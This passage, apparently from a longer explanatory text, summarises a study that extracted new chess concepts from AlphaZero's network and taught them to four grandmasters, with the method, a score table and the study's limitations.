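AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers found many human chess concepts in its network, although the program had never seen a human game. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people didn't already have and tried to teach those concepts to people.

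To choose a move, AlphaZero compares possible continuations of the game. Schut and colleagues took a continuation that it preferred and a worse one, and looked for a list of weights v, with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t.

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the network's internal numbers at step t of the better and the worse continuation, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The weights then measure something that the better continuation has more of. Nobody has to name the concept beforehand, unlike in the search for force in the planetary networks. The researchers kept a concept only if it seemed to be missing from human games and another AI program improved after seeing examples of it.

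Four grandmasters, all among the best players in the world, then took part in an experiment. Each first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. Next they saw AlphaZero's analysis of the same puzzles. Finally they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, gives the scores as percentages, which correspond to these numbers of puzzles:

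| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Everybody improved, and their combined score rose from 13 of 52 puzzles to 24. In one of the first puzzles, AlphaZero moved a bishop to a square where Black would chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated. A grandmaster had moved the bishop straight to its final square. After seeing the analysis, the grandmaster could explain that the detour would make the pawn easier to attack by getting it to move.

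The study was small, and the paper describes no comparison group that practised without AlphaZero's analysis. The second set of puzzles may also have been easier. A solution counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's choice, and the grandmasters sometimes mentioned that move in their comments but decided against it. Teaching didn't always work. One player found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but missed it afterwards in a new puzzle on the same concept.

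The experiment still gives some evidence that people can learn part of what an unreadable network has learned. They learned it from examples rather than a written rule, much as the British laser builders learned by visiting each other's laboratories. Schut and colleagues say it is "difficult to label" the concepts "without oversimplifying them". Other researchers could therefore learn such a concept as a skill before anyone had stated it as a law. Schut and colleagues didn't ask the grandmasters to teach the concepts to other players, so nobody knows whether the skill would spread without AlphaZero.
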